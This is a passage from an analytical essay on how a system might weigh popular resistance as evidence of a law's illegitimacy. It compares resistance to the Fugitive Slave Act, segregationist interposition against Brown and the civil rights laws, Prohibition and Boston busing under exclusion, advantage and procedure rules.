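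State legislatures went further by adopting resolutions of *interposition*. Under this doctrine, a state may place its own authority between its people and the federal government. James J. Kilpatrick, editor of the Richmond News Leader, had revived the idea in a series of editorials, according to the Library of Virginia. In January 1956 the Alabama legislature declared the school decisions "null, void and of no effect". *Alabama Legislature 'Nullifies,' Studies 'Free Choice' Plan* (Southern School News, 1956) reports that the House vote was 86 to 4. By the end of 1956, eight Southern legislatures had adopted such resolutions, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism.

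The resolutions may have had little effect. *Interposition* (Southern School News, 1956) reports that Virginia's attorney general praised his state's resolution as a protest but held that it did not suspend enforcement of Brown. J. P. Coleman, the governor-elect of Mississippi, promised that his state would never integrate, but Southern School News (1956) reported that he called nullification "legal poppycock" and told a state committee that Mississippi must keep segregation legally, through the courts. When Florida's legislature passed a resolution in 1957, Governor LeRoy Collins wrote on it that, if anyone took it seriously, it was "anarchy and rebellion against the nation". The Library of Congress reproduces his note. A designer would have to decide whether a resolution that binds nobody counts as defiance, and whether a legislature's vote commits a state when the governor disagrees.

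In September 1958 Virginia's governor closed schools in Norfolk, Charlottesville and Warren County rather than let them integrate. The closures shut out nearly 13,000 pupils until courts ended them early the next year. Prince Edward County closed its entire public school system in 1959. Most white children there went to a new private academy, while most Black children had little or no formal schooling for several years. The Supreme Court ruled against the county in May 1964, less than six weeks before Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act.

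### From Brown to the two statutes

The resolutions of 1956 defied Brown, and a system would be wrong to count them as defiance of the civil rights laws, because Congress had not yet passed either law. For schools, the laws are closely connected to Brown, because Titles IV and VI of the Civil Rights Act gave federal officials new ways to enforce it. In 1966 Alabama's legislature used the same tactic against Title VI when it declared void the desegregation agreements that school boards had made to keep their federal money.

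State judges in Alabama also obstructed the Voting Rights Act by ordering county officials not to enrol voters whom federal examiners had approved. South Carolina instead sued, asking the Supreme Court to block the Act's main provisions. According to Milestone Documents' *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, the state argued that Congress had intruded on an area reserved to the states and had violated the equality of the states by singling some of them out. It also called the Act a bill of attainder, a law that punishes someone without a trial.

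In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, the U.S. Supreme Court invited every state to give its views. Five other Southern states supported South Carolina, and 21 states, including Wisconsin, supported the federal government. The Court upheld the Act in March 1966. It held that Congress could use any rational means to enforce the ban on racial discrimination in voting, under the power granted by Section 2 of the Fifteenth Amendment. It also held that the equality of the states concerned only the terms on which they joined the Union, and that the protection against bills of attainder belonged to individuals, not states. Justice Hugo Black dissented in part, because he thought preclearance made states plead in Washington for permission to pass their own laws.

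South Carolina's lawsuit was hardly defiance, since the state was asking a federal court to decide. Counting lawsuits under the rule would penalise a law because its opponents had used the proper channels, though excluding them would leave out the best-known state challenge to the Voting Rights Act. Even without the lawsuit, the rule would discount the Act because of the Alabama judges' orders.

### Personal liberty laws

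Northern states were already obstructing the return of fugitives before the 1850 Act. Baker's *Personal Liberty Laws* describes statutes that free states passed between 1780 and 1859 to protect Black residents from kidnappers and from slaveholders' claims. Pennsylvania's 1826 law made it a crime to carry someone off as a slave without a certificate from a state judge or magistrate. In 1837 Edward Prigg took Margaret Morgan and her children from Pennsylvania to Maryland without a certificate, and a Pennsylvania court convicted him of kidnapping.

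The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in Prigg v. Pennsylvania (1842). Justice Joseph Story wrote that the Constitution gave slaveholders a right to recover fugitives, that only Congress could legislate to enforce it, and that states could not obstruct it. But he added that the federal government could not compel state officers to help. Massachusetts relied on this in 1843 when it forbade its officials to help arrest fugitives and barred the use of its jails to hold them. After 1850 several states passed stronger laws, some of which promised accused people a jury trial. In 1858 Massachusetts removed Edward Loring as a state judge because, as a federal commissioner, he had sent Anthony Burns back to slavery.

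Under Prigg, a state could withhold its help but could not let a jury overrule a federal commissioner. The 1850 Act placed its main duties on federal officers and private citizens, so a Northern sheriff could decline to help without violating it. The Voting Rights Act placed duties on local officials, so an Alabama registrar who refused to act was breaking the law. If the rule counted only unlawful refusals, the North would tend to show less defiance than the South.

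### Wisconsin and Ableman v. Booth

Wisconsin went furthest in resisting the Fugitive Slave Act. In March 1854 Sherman Booth, an antislavery journalist in Milwaukee, helped free Joshua Glover from the local jail. Glover had escaped from slavery in Missouri. A federal commissioner had Booth arrested, but Justice Abram Smith of the state supreme court ordered his release, and the full court agreed that the Act was unconstitutional. No other state's highest court struck it down, according to Ranney's *Chief Justice Dixon and the states rights movement*.

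*American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints the opinions, which contain two separate arguments. Smith argued that Congress had no power to legislate on fugitives. The Constitution expressly lets Congress pass laws about how states recognise each other's public records, but the clause on fugitives contains no such grant. Smith concluded that the states had the duty to return fugitives, and that their courts should first determine whether the person owed the labour.

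Chief Justice Edward Whiton, writing for the court, objected that the accused had no jury and that commissioners, who were not judges, decided questions that only judges could decide. He added that under the Act a claimant could get a court in his own state to record that a free citizen of Wisconsin owed him labour and had escaped. The accused would not be there to question the witnesses, and the commissioner would then have to treat the record as conclusive on both points.

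Justice Samuel Crawford dissented. He thought the Supreme Court had already settled that Congress had the power, and he pointed out that people accused of crimes were also sent to other states without first getting a jury trial. The comparison is fair, but it supports the Act less than he thought, because a suspected thief could expect a trial where he was sent, whereas the record under the 1850 Act had already established that the accused was a slave.

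A federal court later convicted Booth, and the Wisconsin judges freed him again. In Ableman v. Booth (1859) the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that a state judge who learned that someone was in federal custody could not take the case any further. Otherwise, Taney reasoned, the federal government could punish offences against its laws only with the consent of the state where they took place. Within two weeks, Wisconsin's legislature passed a resolution declaring the Court's action "without authority, void, and of no force" (reprinted in Teaching American History's *Joint Resolution Relative to the Decision of the United States Supreme Court*).

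### The same argument in 1859 and 1956

Wisconsin's legislators borrowed much of their resolution from the Kentucky Resolutions of 1798, in which Thomas Jefferson attacked federal laws that made it a crime to criticise the government. Jefferson argued that the Constitution is a compact among sovereign states with no common judge, so "each party has an equal right to judge for itself" whether someone has broken it. In January 1956 a Mississippi judge, M. M. McGowan, used the same sentence to defend segregation. His pamphlet *Interposition or Nullification* (McGowan, 1956), from the collection of the segregationist Citizens' Councils, sets out the case for defying Brown in questions and answers.

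The table puts the steps of the argument side by side, along with those in South Carolina's lawsuit.

| Step | Wisconsin, 1854–59 | McGowan, 1956 | South Carolina, 1965–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where federal power comes from | The states granted limited powers by compact | The states granted limited powers by compact | The Constitution left much of the control over voting to the states |
| The alleged excess | Congress legislated on fugitives and gave judicial power to commissioners; the Supreme Court then reviewed a state court's judgment | The Supreme Court took over education, which the states had kept for themselves | Congress overrode state voting rules and singled out some states |
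| Who may judge | Each state | Each state, until three-quarters of the states settle the matter by amendment | The Supreme Court |
| What follows | State courts free federal prisoners, and the state defies the ruling | The state refuses to obey | The Court should forbid enforcement |

All three accused a branch of the federal government of exceeding its powers. Wisconsin and McGowan also claimed that a state could decide for itself whether that had happened. South Carolina did not need to claim this in its lawsuit.

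McGowan cited Northern resistance to the 1850 Act as a precedent. His list of past nullifications included Wisconsin in 1859 and "some thirteen other northern states", and he wrote after each that nothing was done. He was wrong about Wisconsin, where federal authorities rearrested Booth. Booth refused to pay a $1,000 fine, so he stayed in prison well beyond his thirty-day sentence, until President James Buchanan pardoned him on the last day of Buchanan's term.

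Other segregationists were vaguer. Representative John Bell Williams of Mississippi told the House in *Interposition, The Barrier Against Tyranny* (1956) that other states had used interposition in the nineteenth century, but he relied mainly on Jefferson and James Madison. The explanatory article on interposition in Southern School News included the Booth case among examples of state defiance, but described the relevance of all of them to desegregation as doubtful. So some defenders of segregation did cite the North's resistance in support of their case, though it was probably not central to it.

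The Supreme Court used the same episode against them. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, and President Dwight Eisenhower sent federal troops to get them in. The school board then asked to postpone desegregation because of the hostility that state officials had stirred up. The justices refused in Cooper v. Aaron (1958), noting that state officials swear an oath to support the Constitution and quoting Taney's explanation in Ableman that this oath was meant to guard against state resistance and evasion. According to the decision's official summary, state officials could not nullify Black children's rights "openly and directly" or indirectly through evasive schemes.

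Taney's reasoning, which had sent an abolitionist back to prison, helped Black children get into school a century later. Like the argument for interposition, it applies to any federal law, regardless of what the law does. A critic of segregation could also think that the Court claimed too much in *Cooper*. *The Irrepressible Myth of Cooper v. Aaron* (2019) disputes the Court's description of its own supremacy as basic and settled. According to the editor of Teaching American History's *Cooper v. Aaron*, the Court's claim that its interpretations bind everyone, rather than only the parties to a case, was new in 1958.

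Politicians on both sides also changed their theory of federal power when their interests changed. Foner observes in *When the South Wasn't Such a Fan of States' Rights* that white Southerners, who usually defended local rights, wanted vigorous federal action against fugitive slaves, while some Northern states practised nullification. According to *Rethinking Ableman v. Booth and States' Rights in Wisconsin*, states' rights dominated Wisconsin elections until Republicans found the theory inconvenient in 1860. South Carolina had nullified a federal tariff in 1832, yet when it seceded in December 1860 it complained that thirteen Northern states had nullified acts of Congress or made them useless.

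If politicians appeal to states' rights whenever they are losing in Washington, they are about as likely to do so against a good law as against a bad one, so the appeal has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Williams asked the House to set aside the "merits or demerits" of segregation and consider only the constitutional question. A system can learn very little about a law's merits from an argument that a politician can make without mentioning them.

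### Calhoun's case for a regional veto

John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina senator and former vice president who led the defence of nullification, offered the strongest theory of why a region's refusal should count. *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, starts from the premise that people feel their own interests more strongly than other people's. He argues that those who hold power will therefore tend to use it for themselves, and that elections make rulers answer to a majority but don't stop that majority from exploiting everyone else.

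Suppose 60 people live in the North and 40 in the South, and that a tariff gains each Northerner $2 and costs each Southerner $5. The tariff passes 60 to 40, although the gains total $120 and the losses $200. Calhoun proposed consulting each major interest separately and giving each a veto. He called agreement among all of them a *concurrent majority*, as opposed to a numerical majority of individual voters. He answered the objection that nothing would ever pass by arguing that people who must agree usually find a compromise, as jurors do when the law requires a unanimous verdict.

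This gives a defender of the official defiance version an argument that the jury theorem could not provide. If a society consists of several communities and one of them refuses a law, the law may reflect only the values of the others. A system should then give the law less weight as evidence of the whole society's values, even if the resisters are outnumbered and mistaken. The tariff example also shows that the worry about majorities is serious.

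The nullifiers proposed that a state could suspend a federal law unless three-quarters of the states overruled it. Madison, whose Virginia Resolutions they cited, thought this gave power to a small minority. In an 1830 letter he calculated that seven of the 24 states could dictate to the other 17. Blocking a law also protects whoever benefits from the existing arrangement. For example, a Southern veto of the Civil Rights Act in 1964 would have kept segregation in place.

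A more damaging reply is that a regional veto belongs to those who govern the region and does not protect everyone who lives there. Calhoun's theory requires an institution to represent each interest, and for the South that institution was the state government. Most of South Carolina's residents in 1850 were enslaved, but the legislature that claimed to speak for the state represented the people who enslaved them. Calhoun's own first premise implies that those who hold the veto will use it for themselves.

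Applied consistently, Calhoun's theory of the concurrent majority would also have given Black Southerners a veto. Their interests were as distinct as any group's in the country, and they could have vetoed the segregation laws long before white Southerners had a civil rights law to block. Calhoun avoided this result by insisting that liberty was a reward that some peoples had earned and others had not. The theory doesn't require that premise, and adopting it would settle in advance whose values a system learns.

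Even if white Southerners counted as the whole South, the theory would not distinguish the three laws. The North was a major interest too, and if its governments' resistance amounted to a veto, the 1850 Act lacked a concurrent majority. Calhoun would have rejected this conclusion. In his last major speech, weeks before he died in March 1850, he demanded that the North return fugitives faithfully. He could have argued that the Northern states had already consented by ratifying a Constitution that contained the fugitive clause.

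But considering consent to the Constitution would make the rule worse. The rule would not discount the 1850 Act, but it could discount the civil rights laws if the Southern states had never freely accepted the amendments that authorized them. McGowan complained that Southern states had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment under military control. South Carolina did face military pressure, but the legislature that ratified the amendment in 1868 was the first that Black men had helped to elect. More of the state's people had a say in that decision than in ratifying the original Constitution.

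### Counting states and sorting objections

A designer might try to distinguish the laws by how many states defied them. The thirteen states on South Carolina's list made up 39% of the 33 states in 1860. Legislatures in eight states (17%) had adopted interposition resolutions by the end of 1956, and South Carolina and its five supporters in 1966 made up 12% of the states. If those figures measured defiance, a 25% threshold would discount the Fugitive Slave Act but not the civil rights laws.

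The first figure, however, came from secessionists who wanted to make the North look lawless. Their list included Indiana and Illinois, which then had laws to keep Black people from settling there. If the designer counted only states whose highest court had declared the 1850 Act void, only Wisconsin, 3% of the states, would qualify, and the same threshold would leave all three laws at full weight. The second figure measures defiance of Brown rather than of the Civil Rights Act, and the third counts a lawsuit as defiance. Without a threshold, the rule discounts all three laws, because at least one state obstructed each one.

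The content of the constitutional objection seems a better guide, though an imperfect one. Whiton objected that the 1850 Act denied individuals a jury and due process, whereas segregationist officials mostly complained about the powers of states. A system could therefore discount a law only when the objection concerns individual rights. But the owner of the Heart of Atlanta Motel also appealed to individual rights, arguing that making him rent rooms to Black guests took his liberty and property without due process and even subjected him to involuntary servitude.

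Judging the quality of the legal arguments wouldn't help much either. Smith had a stronger textual case than South Carolina had in 1966, because the Fifteenth Amendment expressly gives Congress power to enforce it and the fugitive clause does not. But opponents of the Civil Rights Act could cite the Civil Rights Cases (1883), in which the Supreme Court struck down an earlier federal ban on discrimination in inns and theatres. Legal arguments can also gain strength as circumstances change. Teaching American History's *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* notes that in Shelby County v. Holder (2013) the Court ruled that Congress could no longer use the Voting Rights Act's coverage formula to decide which places needed preclearance. The Court relied partly on the equality of the states, a principle it had refused to apply to the original Act in 1966. The 2013 ruling doesn't make the 1965 Act a worse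 guide to what Americans valued.

The quality of a constitutional objection depends heavily on how the framers drafted the Constitution. Smith's main argument would have failed if they had added a sentence letting Congress enforce the fugitive clause, and Whiton's would have failed too if Congress had then provided juries and proper judges. Even with both changes, a slaveholder with good evidence could have taken Joshua Glover back to Missouri.

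## Separating the cases by who bears the burden and who had a say

Joshua Glover had no vote for the Congress that passed the Fugitive Slave Act, and the Act barred him from testifying at a hearing about his own freedom. The owner of the Heart of Atlanta Motel could vote, and he argued his own case before the Supreme Court. A count of resisters doesn't reflect such differences, but a designer could use them in several ways. An *exclusion rule* would give more weight to resistance from people who had no say in making the law. An *advantage rule* would exclude resistance that defends an advantage over others. Under a *procedure rule*, the designer would ask whether the law binds everyone alike and gives the people it accuses a fair hearing.

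### People shut out of lawmaking

The idea behind the exclusion rule is familiar in American constitutional law. In 1938 the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk", skimmed milk mixed with non-dairy fat, across state lines. According to the National Constitution Center's *United States v. Carolene Products Co*, the Court asked only whether the ban had a rational connection to public health and safety. But in the opinion's fourth footnote, Justice Harlan Stone suggested that judges might need to examine some laws more strictly. His examples included laws that restrict voting and other political processes people could use to get bad laws repealed. They also included laws aimed at racial, religious or national minorities, because prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" can stop those processes from protecting them.

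The legal scholar John Hart Ely built a theory on the footnote. Ely (1978), in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, begins with two ways elected government protects people. Legislators live under the laws they pass, and a majority they treat badly can vote them out. Neither protection helps a minority much, because legislators can treat the minority worse than they treat themselves and the majority. Ely wants courts to keep the political process open to everyone. He also wants officials who provide a benefit for people like themselves to provide it for others, or explain convincingly why not.

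Martin Luther King wrote *Letter From a Birmingham Jail* in April 1963, while in jail for leading a protest march. King (1963) judges laws mainly by whether they agree with the moral law, but he adds two tests that rely less on theology. A law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority without binding itself. It is also unjust if it falls on a minority that "had no part in enacting or devising the law" because officials denied it the vote. King asked how anyone could call Alabama's legislature democratically elected when some counties with a Black majority had no registered Black voters.

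King wrote of a "numerical or power majority", so his first test also covers a small group that rules a larger one. Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, criticises the footnote for leaving out that case. He argues that if a group with 75% of the electorate kept losing to a minority, that would be even clearer evidence of a broken process than if a group with 12% kept losing.

Stone, Ely and King were judging laws rather than resistance to them, but Bayes' theorem connects the two. A legislature that doesn't need a group's votes has less reason to avoid wronging it, so a law that burdens such a group is more likely to be illegitimate, even before we consider resistance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probability of illegitimacy is 0.5 rather than 0.2. Resistance is dangerous for people without political power, so the probability of heavy resistance might be only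 0.3 even if the law is illegitimate. They also have few privileges to defend, so the probability of heavy resistance might be 0.03 if the law is legitimate. The likelihood ratio is 10, and heavy resistance raises the probability of illegitimacy to about 0.91.

If the group doesn't resist, the probability falls only from 0.5 to about 0.42, whereas a lack of resistance halved it in the earlier numbers for laws in general. Under the exclusion rule, a segregation ordinance that nobody dares to challenge therefore remains somewhat suspect. That suspicion comes from the exclusion, which raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 before the system looked for resistance. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems may both reproduce and magnify the biases in existing law, which is a reason to check who could vote even when nobody protested.

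### Whose resistance to the Fugitive Slave Act counts

The exclusion rule gives the right answer for all three statutes. White Southerners, who could vote and held nearly all the region's offices, resisted the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act. Black Southerners, who had little or no say, mostly supported both laws, so the rule does not discount either one. The Fugitive Slave Act burdened enslaved people, who had no vote anywhere. It also endangered free Black Northerners, who could vote on the same terms as white men in only five states, all in New England. The rule discounts this Act because it gives heavy weight to both groups' resistance.

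Most Northern resisters, however, were not the Act's main victims. White abolitionists might have to pay a fine or refuse to join a chase, but no commissioner would send them into slavery. The men among them could usually vote, so by the logic of the rule they had been outvoted. Some resisters were in real danger, such as the Black Bostonians who carried Shadrach Minkins out of a federal courtroom in February 1851. But a system that relied on Northern speeches, petitions and state laws would mostly record the views of people whom the Act could not enslave.

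The most direct resistance was flight. The Act enforced a slaveholder's claim to another person's labour, and someone who escaped from Missouri to Wisconsin was rejecting that claim. A system could easily miss this resistance, because people had been escaping long before 1850 and those who escaped afterwards seldom left a statement of what they thought of the statute. Flight was also rare. Even the highest estimate of escapes over the decade would be less than 1% of the enslaved population. Patrols, distance and the prospect of leaving children behind explain the low rate far better than consent does, so a system that applied an ordinary threshold to that rate would be badly wrong to dismiss the resistance.

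### White Southerners as a minority in Congress

People who are always outvoted may feel that their vote is worth little. In December 1963 Senator Richard Russell complained to a Georgia voter that both parties were chasing minority votes and ignoring white Southern opinion, according to Utah Valley University's *Civil Rights Act of 1964 Document Set*. White Southerners were concentrated in one region and outnumbered in Congress, so an advocate could try to present them as the kind of insular minority Stone had in mind.

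Ackerman answers much of this complaint with his account of democracy. "Minorities are supposed to lose in a democratic system," he writes, even when they are sure that the majority is wrong. They are entitled to take part and to try to persuade a later majority. He is more concerned about a group that can vote but that nobody will bargain with. In his extreme case, legislators would rather see their own bills fail than accept the minority's help.

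Southern members of Congress were never in that position. Northern Democrats had long relied on them for majorities, and Republicans joined them to block labour and welfare bills. In 1964 Southerners chaired the Senate's Judiciary and Armed Services committees and the House Rules Committee. Southern senators held up the Civil Rights Act for about 60 working days. Southern states also had extra House seats because their Black residents counted toward apportionment, even though registrars kept most of those residents from voting.

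Ackerman even thinks that insularity is usually a political asset. People in a close-knit group can shame neighbours who don't contribute to the cause, spread messages cheaply through churches and businesses, and choose leaders they already know. If they live in the same places, they can also elect their own representatives. He does not apply this to white Southerners, but they had all these assets. He proposes testing whether a group has less influence than it should by comparing it with an imaginary group of the same size that faces no unfair obstacle. An imaginary region with 22 senators would also have lost the vote on the Civil Rights Act, since 72 of the other 78 senators supported it.

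That comparison was easy because the vote was so lopsided. Strauss objects in *Is Carolene Products Obsolete* that the footnote requires courts to assess different groups' political power, which judges do not seem well equipped to do. A machine would have the same trouble. Counting registered voters is much easier than estimating how often a group ought to win, but a system that counted only formal exclusion would miss groups that can vote but have little influence. Ackerman thinks that once everyone can vote, the least influential groups will often be scattered or hard to identify, such as the poor.

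The exclusion rule can also give extra weight to the wrong people. After the Civil War, Tennessee took the vote away from most former Confederates, and in 1867 its legislature gave the vote to Black men. The Ku Klux Klan, which former Confederates had founded there, used violence against Black people and their allies. Many Klansmen had no say in electing the legislature, so under the rule their resistance would count more than that of ordinary voters.

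A designer could make an exception for people who had lost the vote for rebellion, but the system would then need a standard for who deserves a vote, as it already does for children, prisoners and foreign residents. The exclusion rule changes the likelihood ratio for factual reasons, but it also depends on a moral premise about who should have had a say.

### Resistance that defends an advantage

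An Alabama registrar who fought the Voting Rights Act wanted to keep his power to refuse to register other people. The argument for ignoring his resistance comes from a debate about which preferences a society should count when adding up what its members want.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguished *personal preferences*, which concern what a person gets for himself, from *external preferences*, which concern what other people get. One of his examples was Heman Sweatt, whom the University of Texas law school rejected in 1946 because he was Black. Dworkin objected that even if excluding Black students satisfied more preferences in Texas than it frustrated, the total would include white people's wishes about how the state should treat Black people, so Sweatt's chances would depend on how much respect others had for him. Dworkin thought that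 even a white student's apparently personal preference for white classmates often depended on contempt for Black people, and that it corrupted the total in the same way.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi excluded a narrower class of preferences, the antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He held that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, so it cannot oblige anyone to help satisfy a wish to hurt others. A malicious person's other preferences still count.

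Dworkin's distinction would work badly for the 1850 Act. A white farmer in Ohio who hid a fugitive was acting on a preference about someone else's life, and Dworkin excluded kind external preferences as well as hostile ones. He thought counting the kind ones would give extra weight to people who happened to have many well-wishers. A system that applied this rule to resistance would ignore most of what white Northerners did, apart from their objections to joining the chase themselves. Harsanyi's approach would count the farmer's goodwill and leave out a segregationist's contempt.

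The advantage rule therefore works best if it ignores resistance only when the resisters are defending a power over other people. It still counts resistance by people who are defending their own liberty or, out of goodwill, someone else's. The rule then ignores resistance by the registrar and by a restaurant owner who wants to keep Black customers subordinate, but counts resistance by the fugitive and the farmer. It again gives the right answer for all three statutes, provided that not too many opponents of Title II were defending their own liberty.

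### Self-interest and entitlement

In Bayesian terms, ignoring resistance as evidence of a law's illegitimacy means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. The earlier argument for ignoring it was that people fight for what benefits them whether or not the law is just. But that argument also applies to people fleeing slavery. Almost anyone would flee slavery if they could, whatever they thought of the law, so self-interest explains their flight as easily as it explains a segregationist's protest.

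A system that ignored self-interested resistance would give the most weight to the Ohio farmer, who had nothing to gain by taking the risk. It might still discount the Fugitive Slave Act, but it would leave out the resistance of the fugitives, who had the strongest complaint. To count the fugitive's resistance and ignore the segregationist's, the system needs the moral premise that people have a claim to their own liberty but no such claim to control others. A better estimate of the likelihood ratio can't replace that premise.

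A slaveholder would have rejected the premise, because he saw the fugitive as taking his property and the farmer as helping a thief. So the system needs an account of who is entitled to what before it can decide who is defending an unfair advantage. The rule is still useful, because a designer can hold that nobody may own another person without having an opinion about every statute, and can then apply that conviction to laws nobody has considered. But the same rule would lead a system built on the slaveholder's view of property to ignore the abolitionists.

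Some powers over others are also worth defending. In 1922 Oregon's voters passed a law requiring most children to attend public schools. Private schools challenged it, and the Supreme Court struck it down in Pierce v. Society of Sisters (1925), which Stone cited in his footnote. Parents who opposed the law wanted to keep a power over their children, so a designer applying the advantage rule would ignore them unless the rule had an exception. To write that exception, the designer would need a view about what parents may decide.

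### The shopkeeper's liberty

Title II of the Civil Rights Act is a harder case because both sides could claim a liberty. On the day Johnson signed the Act, the barbershop of the Muehlebach Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, refused to serve Eugene Young, a Black 13-year-old. A barber there named Lloyd Soper cut his hair the next morning, according to Utah Valley University's collection. A libertarian can be glad that Young got his haircut and still object that the law took away the shop's freedom to choose its customers.

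Barry Goldwater made an argument of this kind in the Senate. He said he opposed segregation, but he voted against the bill because he thought Titles II and VII gave the federal government unconstitutional control over private business. He also predicted that enforcement would require a huge federal police force and encourage neighbours to spy on one another. The legal scholar Herbert Wechsler had described the underlying conflict in *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law* (1959), an article about school segregation. He wrote that segregation denies company to people who want it, while integration forces it on people who don't. He wanted a neutral principle for choosing between them and said he had not yet found one.

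One reply is that Title II left intimate association alone, since it exempted private clubs and small lodgings where the owner lived. The Muehlebach's barbers, by contrast, cut strangers' hair for money. A libertarian could answer that the issue is property rather than intimacy, and that an owner has the right to refuse customers even for a bad reason. The dispute is then about what rights come with owning a business, which the advantage rule cannot settle.

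The libertarian can also compare Title II, which required barbers to cut hair, with the Fugitive Slave Act, which commanded bystanders to help catch fugitives. If a system counts objections to compulsory service against one law, consistency seems to require counting them against the other. The compulsion differs in degree, because a barber has chosen to serve the public and can leave the trade, while a bystander may just have been walking down the street. But the most important difference is that the bystander had to help take away someone's freedom, while the barber had to provide his usual service at his usual price. A system can recognise that difference only if it judges what the two laws were for.

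Goldwater's reasons matter less to the result if few people resisted because of them. Until 1963, Birmingham's city code required restaurants that served both races to separate them with a partition at least seven feet high. An owner who wanted to seat everyone together could not legally do so, and the politicians who enforced the code had little standing to complain a year later about freedom of association. Kuziemko and Washington also found that white Southerners differed from other white Americans mainly on race, which is evidence against a general Southern hostility to regulation. A system would be justified in counting principled libertarians' objections against the Act, but such libertarians probably made up a small part of the resistance.

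### Prohibition

Drinkers did not need a partition or a police force to enjoy their liberty, so Prohibition looks like a law that the advantage rule should discount. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from January 1920. All but two of the 48 states eventually ratified it, but Americans broke it on a vast scale until it was repealed in December 1933. A man who bought whisky from a bootlegger was mainly defending his freedom to drink, so the rule would count his resistance in full.

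Temperance campaigners would have disagreed. They argued that men drank away their wages and beat their wives, who had little legal protection and, in most states, could not vote when the amendment passed. On that view, a husband who defended the saloon was also defending his power over his family. Data on how many bottles of whisky people bought would fit either description, so a machine with only that data could not choose between them.

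The exclusion rule gives a different result. Most of the men who resisted Prohibition could vote, so their resistance gets no extra weight, while many of the women who supported it had been unable to vote. But Congress failed to reapportion the House after the 1920 census, so for the rest of the decade the growing cities, where opposition to Prohibition was strongest, had fewer seats than their populations warranted. A designer who counted under-representation as partial exclusion would therefore move the law somewhat closer to a discount.

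It is also unclear whether Prohibition was morally illegitimate. Few Americans now want it back, and its repeal is good evidence that by 1933 it no longer reflected what most Americans valued. But a law can be unwise without being morally illegitimate in the way that the Fugitive Slave Act was. The heavy resistance to Prohibition is much better evidence that it lacked sociological legitimacy than that it was unjust.

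### Equal treatment and a fair hearing

The procedure rule discounts a law if it exempts the people who made it, or if it takes away something important without a fair hearing. King called a law that the majority imposes on others but does not obey itself "difference made legal", and a law that the majority is willing to follow itself "sameness made legal". Ely traces the same idea to early American politics, when people expected lawmakers to be less inclined to oppress anyone if they had to live under their own laws.

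The 1850 Act fails both parts of the rule. It applied to anyone who had escaped from "service or labor" and did not mention race, but the white members of Congress who voted for it ran no real risk that a commissioner would send them South. King warned that a law can be just on its face and unjust in its application, citing the parade permit rule that Birmingham had used to arrest him. A system would have to look beyond a statute's wording to see whom it affected in practice.

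The alleged fugitive's lack of a fair hearing is easier to see. The Civil Rights Act happened to set the same maximum fine and prison term for criminal contempt in Title II cases as the 1850 Act set for obstructing an arrest. A restaurant owner charged with contempt or a Northerner charged with obstruction could have a jury, but the 1850 Act denied one to the alleged fugitive, who might lose his freedom for life.

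The Voting Rights Act is a harder case. Its strictest provisions applied only in places covered by its formula, so most members of Congress were voting for federal supervision of elections elsewhere. No court could review a finding that a place met the formula. South Carolina objected to both the selective coverage and the lack of review. A covered government could escape these provisions, but it had to prove to a federal court in Washington that it had not used a test to discriminate in the previous five years.

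A defender of the Voting Rights Act can use Ely's standard, which allows unequal treatment if officials explain it convincingly. Congress could point to the record of discrimination by registrars. A defender can also say that the rule should protect people rather than governments, since no resident of South Carolina lost any personal freedom when the state had to submit its election laws for approval. Both replies are good, but they rely on a judgement about which inequalities need a remedy. A system that only checked whether every state had the same duties would discount the Act.

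A fair hearing can also make a bad law seem legitimate when it isn't. Wendel (2014), in *Unjust laws and legal systems*, describes Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, who opposed slavery but enforced the Fugitive Slave Act because he saw it as a regrettable compromise that helped prevent civil war. Suppose Congress had replaced the commissioners with judges as conscientious as Shaw and given every accused person a jury, a lawyer and months to prepare. The courts would have sent fewer free people South by mistake, but after a procedurally fair hearing they would still have sent those whom the slave states counted as slaves.

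### School busing in Boston

In June 1974 a federal judge, W. Arthur Garrity, ruled that Boston's elected School Committee had deliberately segregated the city's schools. He ordered a plan that bused some pupils between neighbourhoods, including mostly white South Boston and mostly Black Roxbury. White crowds threw stones at buses carrying Black children, and many white parents kept their children at home.

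The order does badly on the test of whether it bound everyone alike, because it applied to families in the city and left out the wealthier suburbs, including Wellesley, where Garrity lived. A month later, in Milliken v. Bradley, the Supreme Court made it very difficult for judges to include suburbs in such plans. State legislators from the suburbs had voted for a law against racially imbalanced schools in 1965, when few of their own districts had enough Black pupils for it to matter. A working-class parent in South Boston could fairly say that other people had decided on a burden they did not share. The order does well on the test of a fair hearing, however, because Garrity ruled only after a full trial.

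The exclusion rule does little to help the white resisters, because they could vote and had elected the committee that caused the lawsuit. Black Bostonians could vote too, but the whole city elected all five members, and no Black candidate had won a seat in the twentieth century by the time of the ruling. Ackerman had this kind of weakness in mind, and a count of registered voters would not reveal it.

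The advantage rule depends on motives, and opponents of busing had different ones. Some parents objected to a long bus ride and an unfamiliar school, and others wanted to keep Black children out. Some Black parents had doubts as well. The civil rights lawyer Derrick Bell argued in *Serving Two Masters* (1976) that lawyers had pursued racial balance when many Black families, including some in Boston, cared more about the quality of their children's schools. These families were not defending an advantage, and a system that dismissed all opposition to busing as racism would miss their objections.

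### What each rule needs to assume

The table gives the results if a system applies each rule separately.

| Law | Exclusion rule | Advantage rule | Procedure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act | Full weight | Full weight, unless many resisters were defending a liberty of their own | Full weight |
| Voting Rights Act | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight only if the system accepts unequal duties for states |
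| Fugitive Slave Act | Discounted | Discounted | Discounted |
| Prohibition | Full weight, less clearly if cities count as under-represented | Discounted, if drinking is a personal liberty | Full weight |
| Boston busing | Full weight | Depends on the mix of motives | Discounted for unequal burdens, full weight on the hearing |
| Moral premise | Who should have a say | Who is entitled to what | Which differences need a justification, and what a fair hearing includes |

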